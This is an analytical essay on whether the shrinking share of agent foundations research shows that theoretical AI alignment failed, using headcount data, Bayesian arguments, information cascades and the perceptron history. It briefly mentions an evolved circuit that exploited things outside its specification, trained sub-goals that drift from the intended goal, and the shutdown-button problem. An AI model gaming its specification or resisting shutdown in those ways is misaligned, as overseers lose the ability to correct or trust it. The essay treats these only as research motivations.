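# Does the decline of agent foundations research show that theoretical AI alignment failed?

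## What is agent foundations, and what would it mean for it to fail?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers look for exact definitions and theorems about agency, reasoning, decision-making and goals, and they want these to hold for any sufficiently capable agent, however it is built. An agent, loosely, is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a chess program, or a future machine more intelligent than both.

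The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, started the agent foundations programme. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its first agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI gave the paper that title later, to distinguish its agenda from a second one the institute was about to pursue in parallel, according to a 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In those years agent foundations was near the centre of alignment research. It is now a small part of a much larger field, and MIRI closed its own team in 2024. Some people infer that theoretical work on alignment was tried and failed. Whether they are right depends on what the researchers were trying to do and especially on what "failed" means.

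### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. To choose well, he only has to work out what each sequence of presses would lead to and pick the sequence with the best result.

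Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Her model also has to include her, because her own decisions are part of the world. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, including any AI system that runs on physical hardware.

AIXI, a mathematical ideal from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, already provides a good theory of agents like Alexei. It considers every computable environment. It gives each program that could generate an environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI is uncomputable, so nothing inside a computable world could be an AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy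 as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, and they sort what is missing into four groups of problems, which they say overlap.

One group is decision theory, which concerns how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is among the facts it is reasoning about. For example, an agent that cares only about money might have to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the five, it assigns that action a probability of zero. The usual formula for what would follow if it did take the five, P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action), then gives 0/0.

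Embedded world-models is the problem of reasoning with a model that has to fit inside the thing it models. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Emmy can't write down even one possible world in full, so the true world is never on her list, and several guarantees about Bayesian learning fail in that case.

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor, whether that is a new agent it builds or an improved version of itself. Like people building advanced AI, the agent needs grounds for believing that its successor will keep to the original goals, even though it can't predict what the successor will think of.

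Subsystem alignment deals with parts of an agent that have their own goals. For example, a system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs. Training a neural network is roughly a search for good solutions, and such a search might find a solution that itself pursues a goal slightly different from what the search rewarded.

### What the theory is for

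Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, describes how agent foundations is supposed to do good, which it calls the programme's "theory of change". Researchers would work out what agents are and what it means for one to be aligned, in terms that don't depend on what the agent runs on. From that they would derive impossibility results and necessary conditions, which designers would eventually use to build systems that stay safe even when they examine and modify themselves.

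A toy problem from Soares and Fallenstein illustrates the middle step. The problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the pressing. They knew of only a partial solution. If someone proved that no preferences of some broad type could do all of this, designers would know to stop looking among preferences of that type, even though nobody had built anything. They could also ask anyone who claimed to have a safe agent how it got around the proof.

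Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in tests isn't enough. Someone also has to know exactly what problem a system is solving, and why it should go on solving it outside the tests. They cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search process in the real world can exploit things that nobody put in the specification, and a machine more intelligent than its makers would find more of them.

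Researchers can't explain why a particular system works until it exists, but they can state the problem beforehand. Agent foundations researchers use computer chess as their example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

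Demski and Garrabrant argue that if nobody understands a program's code, then in the worst case no feasible amount of testing can show that it is safe. Their example is a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 grows faster with length than any computable function. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can understand the code, and much experimental work on neural networks tries to understand how they work.

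The case for agent foundations also rests on a more contestable claim, that in alignment theory must come before application. Soares and Fallenstein accept that the order was reversed in many other fields. But they argue that a system made of poorly understood heuristics might well become superintelligent, and would then probably be impossible to align. If they are wrong about that, agent foundations could still be good science, but alignment could succeed without it.

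Agent foundations research doesn't commit anyone to writing an AI in formal logic. Demski and Garrabrant explicitly reject that idea, and compare their work to science and most alignment research to engineering. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, independent researcher Alex Altair (2023) treats proofs as a way to understand how systems behave, and isn't aiming for "provably-safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities).

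Researchers also differ over how the theory would be used. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, thinks MIRI made the same mistake as Paul Christiano, whose writings did much to turn the field towards ordinary machine learning. In *What just happened* (2026), Ngo writes that both treated understanding intelligence as mainly useful for building aligned AI from scratch. He is instead interested in using agent foundations to align the neural networks that companies will build whether or not they understand intelligence. If the theory is used that way, the success of neural networks doesn't by itself make it redundant.

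### The rest of theoretical alignment

Theoretical alignment is alignment work done mainly through definition, proof and argument, and agent foundations is one part of it. Empirical alignment is done mainly by training, testing and examining existing AI models. For example, an empirical researcher might train a language model to lose its knowledge of dangerous virology, then check whether a little retraining restores it.

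Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes working days spent reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems. Altair sees little use in experiments on current models because these models don't yet display the phenomenon being studied, but thinks the experimenters are right to continue because they are asking other questions. The boundary between theory and experiment isn't sharp. Research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth, involves both proofs and experiments.

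Other theoretical agendas are quite different from MIRI's. Arb Research list one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where researchers try to prove that a safety procedure would work in the limit, given enough human data, training time and network capacity. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants formal explanations of what a particular neural network does that predict its behaviour at least as accurately as running it on many samples would. Neither project needs a general definition of an agent first. Even within agent foundations, Altair notes, some people study what an ideal agent should do, while others ask which systems count as agents at all, or how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

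### The inference, premise by premise

Spelled out, the inference from decline to failure runs like this:

1. The share of alignment research that goes to agent foundations has fallen.
2. It fell because informed people judged the work hopeless.
3. Their judgement is reliable.
4. What holds for agent foundations holds for theoretical alignment as a whole.
5. Therefore theoretical alignment failed.

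Premise 1 can be checked by counting, but Premise 2 is a claim about causes. Researchers can leave a field because other jobs pay better or a grant has ended, without anyone having judged the merits of the research.

Premise 3 is harder to grant because informed people disagree. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on how little serious alignment work there is, is still "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory, the kind MIRI did. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to how people in AI talk about agency. The employee is hardly neutral, but anyone who defends Premise 3 still has to explain whose judgement counts.

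Premise 4 is easy to overlook. The proofs about safety procedures and the explanations of particular networks could succeed even if every problem about Emmy turned out to be unsolvable.

And "hopeless" is doing a lot of work in premise 2. People who say that agent foundations failed may mean any of five things.

### Five things "failed" can mean

People who say agent foundations failed may mean that its claims are false. Evidence about real AI systems could count against the claims that connect its mathematics to machines, though not against a correct theorem. One such claim is that very capable AI will behave like an agent with goals. Another, which Demski and Garrabrant make, is that theories which place the agent outside its world become worse approximations as AI gets smarter.

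They may mean that its problems are ill-posed, so there is no exact definition of agency to find. A critic argues this in a long reply to Altair's 2025 essay. Altair's favourite precedent is computation, an intuitive idea that Alan Turing made exact in 1936 without running experiments. The critic answers that computation may be an exception, since most intuitive ideas have proved hard to define exactly, and that even people, the best examples of agents we have, only partly fit the description of an agent.

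There was a similar exchange in the discussion of an earlier instalment of *What just happened*. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The reply was that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a messy subject and a poorly understood one look alike to the people studying them. That is a fair warning against giving up early, but it is weak evidence that we will find a theory of agency as we did for motion, because a list of famous successes leaves out the elegant theories that failed.

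Or the problems may be clear but unsolvable, with no answer of the kind the researchers want. Soares and Fallenstein thought progress on their problems was possible but were less sure that anyone could fully solve them. Impossibility results, though, are part of what the programme set out to produce. A proof that no preferences could meet the demands of the shutdown button would end one line of work, but it would also be one of the more useful results the theory could offer. Unsolvability would count as failure only if researchers learned nothing like this from it, perhaps because the problems are simply too hard for them, and that is much harder to establish.

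A fourth complaint is that the work is too slow to matter. Even if the theory is right and the problems are solvable, powerful AI may arrive first. Soares and Fallenstein conceded at the outset that early work risked irrelevance, but judged that making no preparations was the larger risk. Altair expected even incremental results to take years. Whether that is too slow depends on timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks, and these can differ by decades.

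Lastly, people may mean that the work was badly carried out. Wei Dai, who proposed one of the decision theories the programme builds on, faults MIRI for planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and possibly just one philosopher. Ngo asks for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and adds that its first step was to solve agent foundations, so it would at least fail without doing much harm. Another participant thinks only MIRI and a few academics have come close to even trying to develop a physics-like theory of intelligence. If either complaint is right, the record so far is weak evidence about what a larger or better-run effort would find.

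Calling agent foundations "hopeless" supports the conclusion that the field tried theory and refuted it only if "hopeless" means that the central claims are false, that the problems are ill-posed, or that they are unsolvable and the attempt would teach nothing useful. Any of these would make the agenda a dead end, meaning there is good reason to think that more time and effort would not reach its stated goal. Slow progress can justify working on something else now, but that decision depends on forecasts of when AI will arrive. Bad execution is, if anything, a reason to try again. So if researchers left agent foundations because they expected AI too soon, their judgement could be entirely reliable without showing that theory had been refuted.

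Premise 4 makes the difficulty worse. The complaint that agent foundations is ill-posed is about the concept of agency, so it doesn't apply to a proof about a debate procedure or an explanation of one particular network. The complaint that it is too slow carries over more easily and might apply to all theoretical work, since everyone faces the same deadline, but it wouldn't refute either agent foundations or the rest of theory.

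## How much has the work shrunk, in people and as a share of the field?

The argument that decline shows failure starts from a fall in research share, the fraction of a field's people, money or papers that goes to one line of work. A share can fall because people leave or because the rest of the field grows, and finding out which happened requires counting the people in that line of work and in the rest of the field.

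There are two usable counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates how many people work at each technical AI safety organisation. Arb Research sorts the year's papers and essays by topic and guesses how many people work on each topic. Neither count seems to have a 2026 edition, so the latest figures are for 2025.

### A headcount by organisation

McAleese listed the organisations known to do technical AI safety research, along with each one's founding year, closing year (if any), category and number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same. The FTE numbers are McAleese's rough, intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications.

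In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical FTEs. The 2025 estimate is about 600, and the best-fitting curve for the years since 2010 has technical FTEs growing by 21% a year. Arb Research also estimated the field's growth at around 20%. At 21% a field doubles in a little over three and a half years, so a group that stays the same size loses half its share in that time.

Four organisations have the tag "agent foundations". MIRI has 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024. Dovetail Research, Alex Altair's group, has 5. CORAL, where Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, has 2, and Orthogonal has 1. Counting every organisation from its founding year until it closed gives these totals:

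| Year | Agent foundations (FTEs) | All technical AI safety (FTEs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12 | 110 | 10.9% |
| 2023 | 18 | 522 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1.3% |

By these figures, the number of people in agent foundations rose by half between 2017 and 2023, while their share of the field fell by more than two thirds. MIRI then closed its team, and by 2025 the share was about an eighth of its 2017 level.

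Most of the growth happened at organisations that didn't exist in 2017, which account for 514 of the 604 FTEs in 2025. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, had no organisation of its own in the 2017 count but had 122 FTEs in the 2025 count. Evaluations, which test what models can and will do, grew from zero to 100 FTEs.

### Did people leave, or did the field grow?

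Agent foundations' share of the field fell both because people left and because the field grew, and it's possible to say roughly how much each contributed. Subtracting percentages doesn't work well, because the answer depends on which change is counted first. The departure of the four FTEs lowers the share by 3.6 percentage points if they leave while the field is still at 110, but by only 0.7 if they leave after it has grown to 604.

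Logarithms avoid this problem. A share is one number divided by another, so the logarithm of its change splits into two parts that add up, whatever the order:

ln(share in 2025 / share in 2017) = ln(8/12) − ln(604/110) = −0.41 − 1.70 = −2.11

The loss of people accounts for about a fifth of the drop in share (0.41 out of 2.11), and growth in the field's total accounts for the rest. If agent foundations had kept its 12 FTEs, its share would still have dropped to 2.0%.

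The main cause of the fall in share changed during the eight years. Up to 2023, the share fell entirely because the field grew, and it would have fallen further if agent foundations hadn't grown too. Between 2023 and 2025, the field grew by only 16%, and about 85% of the fall came from agent foundations losing people.

The claim that the share fell because informed people judged the work hopeless has to explain two separate declines. In the earlier one, newcomers went elsewhere, and there is no sign that existing researchers left in large numbers. Some newcomers may have judged agent foundations hopeless and others may never have heard of it, but the headcount would be the same either way. The later decline came almost entirely from MIRI's decision to close its team. Ten FTEs is a large part of a small field, but what we can learn about the research from that one decision depends on why MIRI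 made it.

### How far to trust the headcount

The biggest weakness is that McAleese assumes each organisation stayed the same size for its whole existence. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 full-time-equivalent safety staff in every year from 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world were then doing this kind of research, and McAleese agreed that the chart's figure of about 50 was too high.

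For the 2022 estimate, McAleese assumed instead that an organisation starts with one FTE and grows steadily to its present size. Applying this to the current table, with the closed organisations reaching full size in 2024, cuts the 2017 total from 110 to about 43. Agent foundations would have had about 8 of those, nearly a fifth of the field. It also has 8 in 2025, so almost all of the fall in its share would come from growth elsewhere.

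Steady growth is a poor assumption for MIRI, which was already 17 years old in 2017. If MIRI is held at ten and everyone else grows steadily, the loss of people explains about a tenth of the fall in share. Under either assumption, the share probably fell more steeply than the table suggests, and even less of the fall was due to people leaving.

The rise from 12 to 18 is much less secure because it depends on Dovetail having had five FTEs since 2022. In the discussion of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), an earlier edition of Arb Research's survey, Altair put the group at two FTEs averaged over 2024 and mentioned that its name hadn't yet appeared in public. If it was no bigger in 2023, agent foundations had 15 FTEs that year, a rise of a quarter from 12. The figures also keep MIRI at ten throughout, so they can't show whether its team was already shrinking before it closed.

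McAleese's headcount also leaves out most independent researchers, because it counts organisations and lists only a couple of individuals separately. Arb Research name Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Thane Ruthenis among the people doing agent foundations in 2025, and none of them is in McAleese's table. Demski and Eisenstat used to work at MIRI, so they drop out of the headcount when MIRI closes its team, even though they continued the research. Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the ten agent foundations outputs that Arb Research list for the year, isn't in the table either.

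If all four worked on it full time, the 2025 headcount would be 12, the same as in 2017. This comparison slightly favors 2025, because the 2017 figure also leaves out independent researchers, and nobody has counted them. Still, adding only four people erases the drop from 12 to 8, so that drop is weak evidence that the work has shrunk.

The total is probably too low as well. A reader estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while the table lists 10. The table also leaves out most academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

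Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. The 2022 analysis put fewer than 50 people in the field in 2016, while the new one puts more than 100. If people always take years to get noticed, the reader argued, the present total may be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese answered that the new list covers more organisations and that the old one assumed they started small, so the revisions are not a direct measure of today's undercount. If the reader is nonetheless right, and most of the missing people are not theorists, then agent foundations' share of the field is already below 1%.

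There is also a correction in the other direction, because the total covers technical AI safety, which is broader than the alignment research the inference is about. Leaving out the organisations that McAleese files under evaluations, security and forecasting reduces the 2025 total to 478 and raises the share to 1.7%. Adding the four missing researchers as well raises it to 2.5%.

McAleese originally listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, but this error no longer affects the result. The rows now add up to 629, of which 604 were still active in 2025, although the total printed under the table is still 645.

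Even the most favourable combination of corrections puts agent foundations at 2.5% of the field, down from at least 11% in 2017, so the first premise is true. The change in the number of people is far less certain. It may have fallen modestly or not at all.

### Counting papers instead

Arb Research's 2025 survey, which covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025, provides a partly independent check. Arb collected and filtered papers and posts, then sorted about 800 links into research agendas. The agendas list 772 outputs in total, excluding the separate lists for each AI company and counting some items more than once. Ten of these, or 1.3%, are under agent foundations. That is the same as the share of people, though both counts are rough and such close agreement is luck.

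For comparison, there are 44 outputs on sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces, and 57 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find faults.

Almost anything can count as one output in the survey, including a long experimental study by a large team. The ten agent foundations outputs include Altair's 2025 essay on what the field is like, a retrospective on Dovetail's fellowship, and technical papers such as one by Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on how AIXI-style theories fail for embedded agents. But Arb Research admit that they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough to write papers about. Much of agent foundations consists of trying to make problems that clear, so the survey probably misses more of it than of other areas.

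The survey also has rough ranges for the number of people. These are the agendas under its "Theory" heading:

| Agenda | What the researchers want | FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Exact accounts of agency, optimisation, decisions and related ideas | Not given | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Agents that can modify themselves and keep their goals | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of learning agents and of alignment between them | 3 | 6 |
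| Natural abstractions | A theory of concepts, and of when two minds' concepts can be translated | 1–10 | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Proofs about when powerful systems would seek power or allow shutdown | 1–10 | 10 |
| Other corrigibility | Ways to keep AI open to correction, and the obstacles to this | 1–10 | 9 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations that predict what a particular network will do | 1–10 | 5 |
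| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety procedure works given enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| High-actuation spaces | A way to describe an AI's goals whatever it runs on | 1–10 | 7 |

The ranges add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, plus those in agent foundations. This total overstates the number of distinct people because some are listed more than once. For example, Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Eisenstat is listed under both agent foundations and natural abstractions.

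By comparison, Arb Research estimate that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Post-training teams at the AI companies do most of this work, after a model's initial training. McAleese counts only 604 people in the entire field, and 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so Arb Research are evidently including people whose job is to make a commercial model behave well, most of whom McAleese leaves out. If those people belong in the field, it has well over 1,000 people, of whom perhaps 0.7% work on agent foundations.

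Estimates of this kind are of little use for measuring change over time. In the survey's first edition, from 2023, Gavin Leech and a co-author guessed that about 1,000 FTEs did the same sort of work. Comparing that with the 2025 estimate would imply that post-training had lost up to half its staff, which is absurd. The number of links is no better as a measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers looked harder.

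The 2023 and 2025 editions both give FTE figures for a few theory agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda went from 2 FTEs to 3. Natural abstractions had about 2 and behaviour alignment theory had 3, and both are now listed as 1 to 10. These figures show no sign of a collapse outside MIRI, but the 1 to 10 range is so wide that either agenda could have grown or shrunk a lot.

### Where theory begins and ends

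The 1.3% figure also depends on a narrow definition of "agent foundations". Tiling agents research fits any reasonable definition, since the programme was set up to find theorems like a proof that an agent will trust its modified successor. The learning-theoretic agenda also fits, and McAleese already counts it by including CORAL. With both included, Arb Research's list has 20 agent foundations outputs, or 2.6%.

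Natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory are harder to classify. Researchers in both areas look for general results about minds or agents, but some also want to apply those results to today's networks. Counting both areas doubles the total again, to 40 outputs and 5.2%.

The whole theory heading comes to 65 outputs, or 8.4%. The survey lists debate and game theory for groups of AI systems under separate headings. Including both brings the total to 83 outputs, or 10.8%, but this overcounts theory because some of the debate papers report experiments. Depending on what counts as theory, the same list could put its share of the field at 1% or 10%.

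If theory is defined more broadly to include the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the headcount is 12 in both 2017 and 2025. ARC, which opened in 2021, works on the heuristic explanations in the table above and has 4 FTEs in McAleese's data, under a separate tag for theoretical research. With ARC included, theory's share of the field still falls from 10.9% to 2.0%, but only because the rest of the field grew.

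The UK's AI Security Institute also has a few theorists. McAleese counts all 50 of its FTEs under evaluations, but Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 FTEs work on asymptotic guarantees, the agenda of the institute's alignment team. Including them brings the 2025 total to 17 to 22 theorists, or about 3 to 4% of the field.

It would be rash to conclude that theoretical alignment as a whole has grown. A broad definition of theoretical work has to apply to 2017 as well, and there were some theorists among the ten people McAleese lists under a miscellaneous heading at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That institute also closed in 2024. Apart from those two closures, neither dataset clearly shows that theorists have left.

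## How much can a falling share tell us about whether a theory is right?

A fall in research share is evidence that an agenda is a dead end only if dead ends lose share more often than other agendas do. If an agenda that wasn't a dead end would have lost just as much share, we learn nothing from the fall, however steep it was.

By Bayes' rule, the fall multiplies the odds of a dead end by the ratio of two probabilities:

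odds after the fall = odds before × P(fall | dead end) / P(fall | sound)

Suppose that, before looking at any headcount, someone is 70% confident that agent foundations is a dead end, which is odds of 7 to 3. The table gives two examples, and every probability in its first two columns of numbers is invented.

| Illustration | P(fall if dead end) | P(fall if sound) | After a fall, 70% becomes | If the share had held, 70% would become |
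|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boom elsewhere in the field | 0.95 | 0.80 | 73% | 37% |
| No boom | 0.90 | 0.30 | 88% | 25% |

A boom in other research areas will probably lower an agenda's share whatever its merits. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a boom that does this, and that without one, researchers leave a dead end 80% of the time and a sound agenda 20% of the time. Then a dead end loses share with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, and a sound agenda with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because these probabilities are so close, someone who was 70% confident that the agenda was a dead end should be only about 73% confident after seeing its share fall.

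If the rest of the field isn't growing, the share falls only when people leave, and they have more reason to leave if the theory has failed. If the probability of a fall is 0.9 when the theory has failed and 0.3 when it hasn't, seeing one raises the estimated probability of failure from 70% to 88%. Anyone who finds the decline damning must be assuming something like these numbers. The result still depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 30% would end at 56% without a boom in the rest of the field, and at 34% with one.

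We also know that research in other areas boomed. That growth accounts for about four fifths of the fall in agent foundations' share since 2017, and growth on that scale would very probably have lowered the share anyway, so even 73% looks a little too high. More of the newcomers would have chosen agent foundations if it had looked promising, but then the evidence is in their reasons for choosing.

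We could also count the same evidence twice. If the 70% already reflects how few results the programme has published, and people left for that reason, their leaving gives us no new evidence. It should change our minds only to the extent that they knew something we didn't.

### Leaving a programme is different from rejecting it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means judging that it is probably true, or at least that scientists may treat it as true. Pursuing it means working on it, for example by making it more precise or applying it to new problems, which doesn't require believing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The model grossly distorts real cities, but researchers widely think it is worth exploring.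 AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody could build, has a similar role in agent foundations.

Hypotheses are plentiful, and testing each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer, drawing on Charles Sanders Peirce, therefore argue that researchers have to weigh what they might learn from a project, and how likely it is to succeed, against the resources it would take. They can ask whether an idea is worth pursuing at all, or more worth pursuing than the alternatives.

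Someone who leaves a research programme has usually decided that other work is a better use of their time. Suppose a year of theoretical work has a 2% chance of producing a result worth 100 points, so it is worth 2 points on average. Suppose also that a year of experiments was worth 1 point in 2015, when there were no capable language models to experiment on, and 5 points by 2025, when there were plenty. A researcher who cares only about points would switch from theory to experiments, even though the theory is as promising as it was before.

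The claim that agent foundations is a dead end is, or is close to, a claim about whether it could work, because it doesn't depend on what else there is to do. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, warns that the everyday notion of "theory choice" hides ambiguities of this kind, including what it means to choose a theory. The inference from decline to failure depends on one of these ambiguities, because it treats people's choices about what to work on as judgments about what could work.

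The two judgements overlap. Duerr and Fischer accept that a theory's early successes are a legitimate reason to pursue it, so disappointing results are a legitimate reason to stop. In the example, researchers would also leave if the chance of a theoretical result fell from 2% to zero. From the outside, this would look the same as leaving because experiments got better, but only leaving because the chance fell to zero would be evidence of a dead end.

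### What insiders know

The best argument for inferring failure from decline is that researchers have private knowledge. Someone who has spent five years on a problem knows which unpublished approaches failed and whether later attempts kept hitting the same obstacle. That person also gives up hard-won skills by leaving. A student who picks interpretability over agent foundations may have read only a couple of essays about each. So an insider's departure is stronger evidence than a newcomer's decision to work on something else.

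As an example with invented numbers, suppose that over some period an insider would leave a dead-end agenda with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.3. If we start out 70% confident that the agenda is a dead end, one departure raises that to 82%. Five departures raise it to almost 99% if the five people decided independently, and most of the argument's force depends on that assumption.

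The falling share of agent foundations research tells us little about whether the theory is right. The drop that followed MIRI's closure of its team reflects one decision rather than ten separate judgments of the research. The former members who continued the research also knew as much about its prospects as anyone.

Asking the people who remain doesn't settle whether the theory is right either. As pessimists leave a programme, the average opinion of those who stay becomes more optimistic, even if nobody has changed their mind.

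### How many departures can amount to one opinion

Researchers also watch each other's choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on how people learn from what others choose. In an information cascade, someone who has seen what others did does the same regardless of their own evidence. This can happen even if everyone is perfectly rational.

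In their basic example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn. We can apply this to the decision to leave a research programme. Each person starts undecided and gets a private hint, right more often than not, about whether the programme is a dead end. Everyone can see the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them.

Ann has only her own hint, so she follows it. Suppose it is bad and she leaves. If Bob's hint is bad too, he leaves. If his hint is good, it cancels what he inferred from Ann's departure, so he tosses a coin.

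Now suppose Bob has left too. Carol knows that Ann's hint was bad and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh one good hint of her own, so she leaves whatever her hint is. Nobody can learn anything about her hint from her choice, so the next person is in the same position and also leaves, as does everyone after that.

If each hint is right two times in three, Ann is wrong 33% of the time. In the model, the people who choose after her settle on the wrong choice two times in seven, or about 29% of the time, so a hundred people do barely better than one. An observer who sees all hundred leave should multiply the odds of a dead end by 2.5, compared with 2 for an observer who sees only Ann leave. If the hundred had decided without watching each other, the majority would almost never be wrong.

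Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down. Experts influence one another too. *Herding, social influence and expert opinion* (Baddeley, 2013) argues that this influence is sometimes valuable among academics, since a hypothesis that many separate studies have verified may well be more probable. But when the evidence is uncertain, academics fall back on rules of thumb, and their beliefs can drift towards what others already think.

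Alignment researchers aren't really in Carol's position, because they can read some of each other's reasons. In a version of the model where everyone can see the earlier hints as well as the earlier decisions, the group eventually makes the right choice. Real researchers are somewhere between the two versions, because they leave some reasons out of what they publish, such as a failed proof or a worry about their career. When the reasons are public, it makes more sense to evaluate them than to count the people who hold them. If ten researchers left because they all trusted the same forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, they left for a single reason, which is about the forecast rather than the theory.

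Cascades are also fragile. People in a cascade are often close to indifferent, so a small amount of new information can reverse the whole crowd's behaviour.

### Neural networks after 1969

Research on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, once declined, and many people took the decline for a refutation. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University developed the perceptron. Its units add up their inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and fire if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a unit fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and".

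No weights will make a single unit compute "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one of the two inputs is on. The threshold can't be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. Each weight has to exceed the threshold, so that either input alone makes the unit fire. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit fires when both inputs are on. Adding a middle layer of units solves the problem. Rosenblatt had a rule that provably trained a single layer to do anything a single layer could do, but nobody in the field had a comparable rule for two layers.

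In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that included proofs of strict limits on what single-layer neural networks can do. For networks with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Research on neural networks then dwindled, and people usually blame the book.

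For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of them had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. They already knew about the limits it described, which a 1961 review had explained using exclusive-or.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried for years to train networks with several layers. Around 1965 it gave up and turned to adaptive filters, using a learning rule it had invented for neural networks. The filters were very successful and came to be used in modems and long-distance telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped at about the same time, when its money was running out and progress was getting harder. It moved to symbolic AI, the rival approach, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules. It hired one of Minsky's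 former students to teach its members the programming language LISP.

These departures are the kind of evidence that the inference requires. The people who left were insiders with private knowledge of a real obstacle, which at least two groups had run into separately. Someone counting departures in 1970 would have had good reason to be pessimistic.

Nils Nilsson, one of those who left the institute, told Olazaran that neural networks still seemed likely to be useful one day, but that "we had reached pretty much as far as we could go". He was judging whether the work was worth pursuing at the time, and he was correct. Onlookers treated judgements like his as a verdict on the whole approach.

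Rosenblatt stayed, but couldn't get money for large machines. A former official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, recalled that it had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, military research money had gone disproportionately to MIT and Stanford since the 1950s. In 1970, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but few people noticed. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

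In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks were hopeless, was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. Papert also objected to this story, comparing it to a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, a 1988 retrospective. Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that treats a theory's "technical superiority" as the outcome of a controversy and never as its cause, which helps explain why this account emphasizes alliances and funding. But Olazaran's own interviews show that the technical problem was real, since Widrow had money and talented students and still couldn't solve it.

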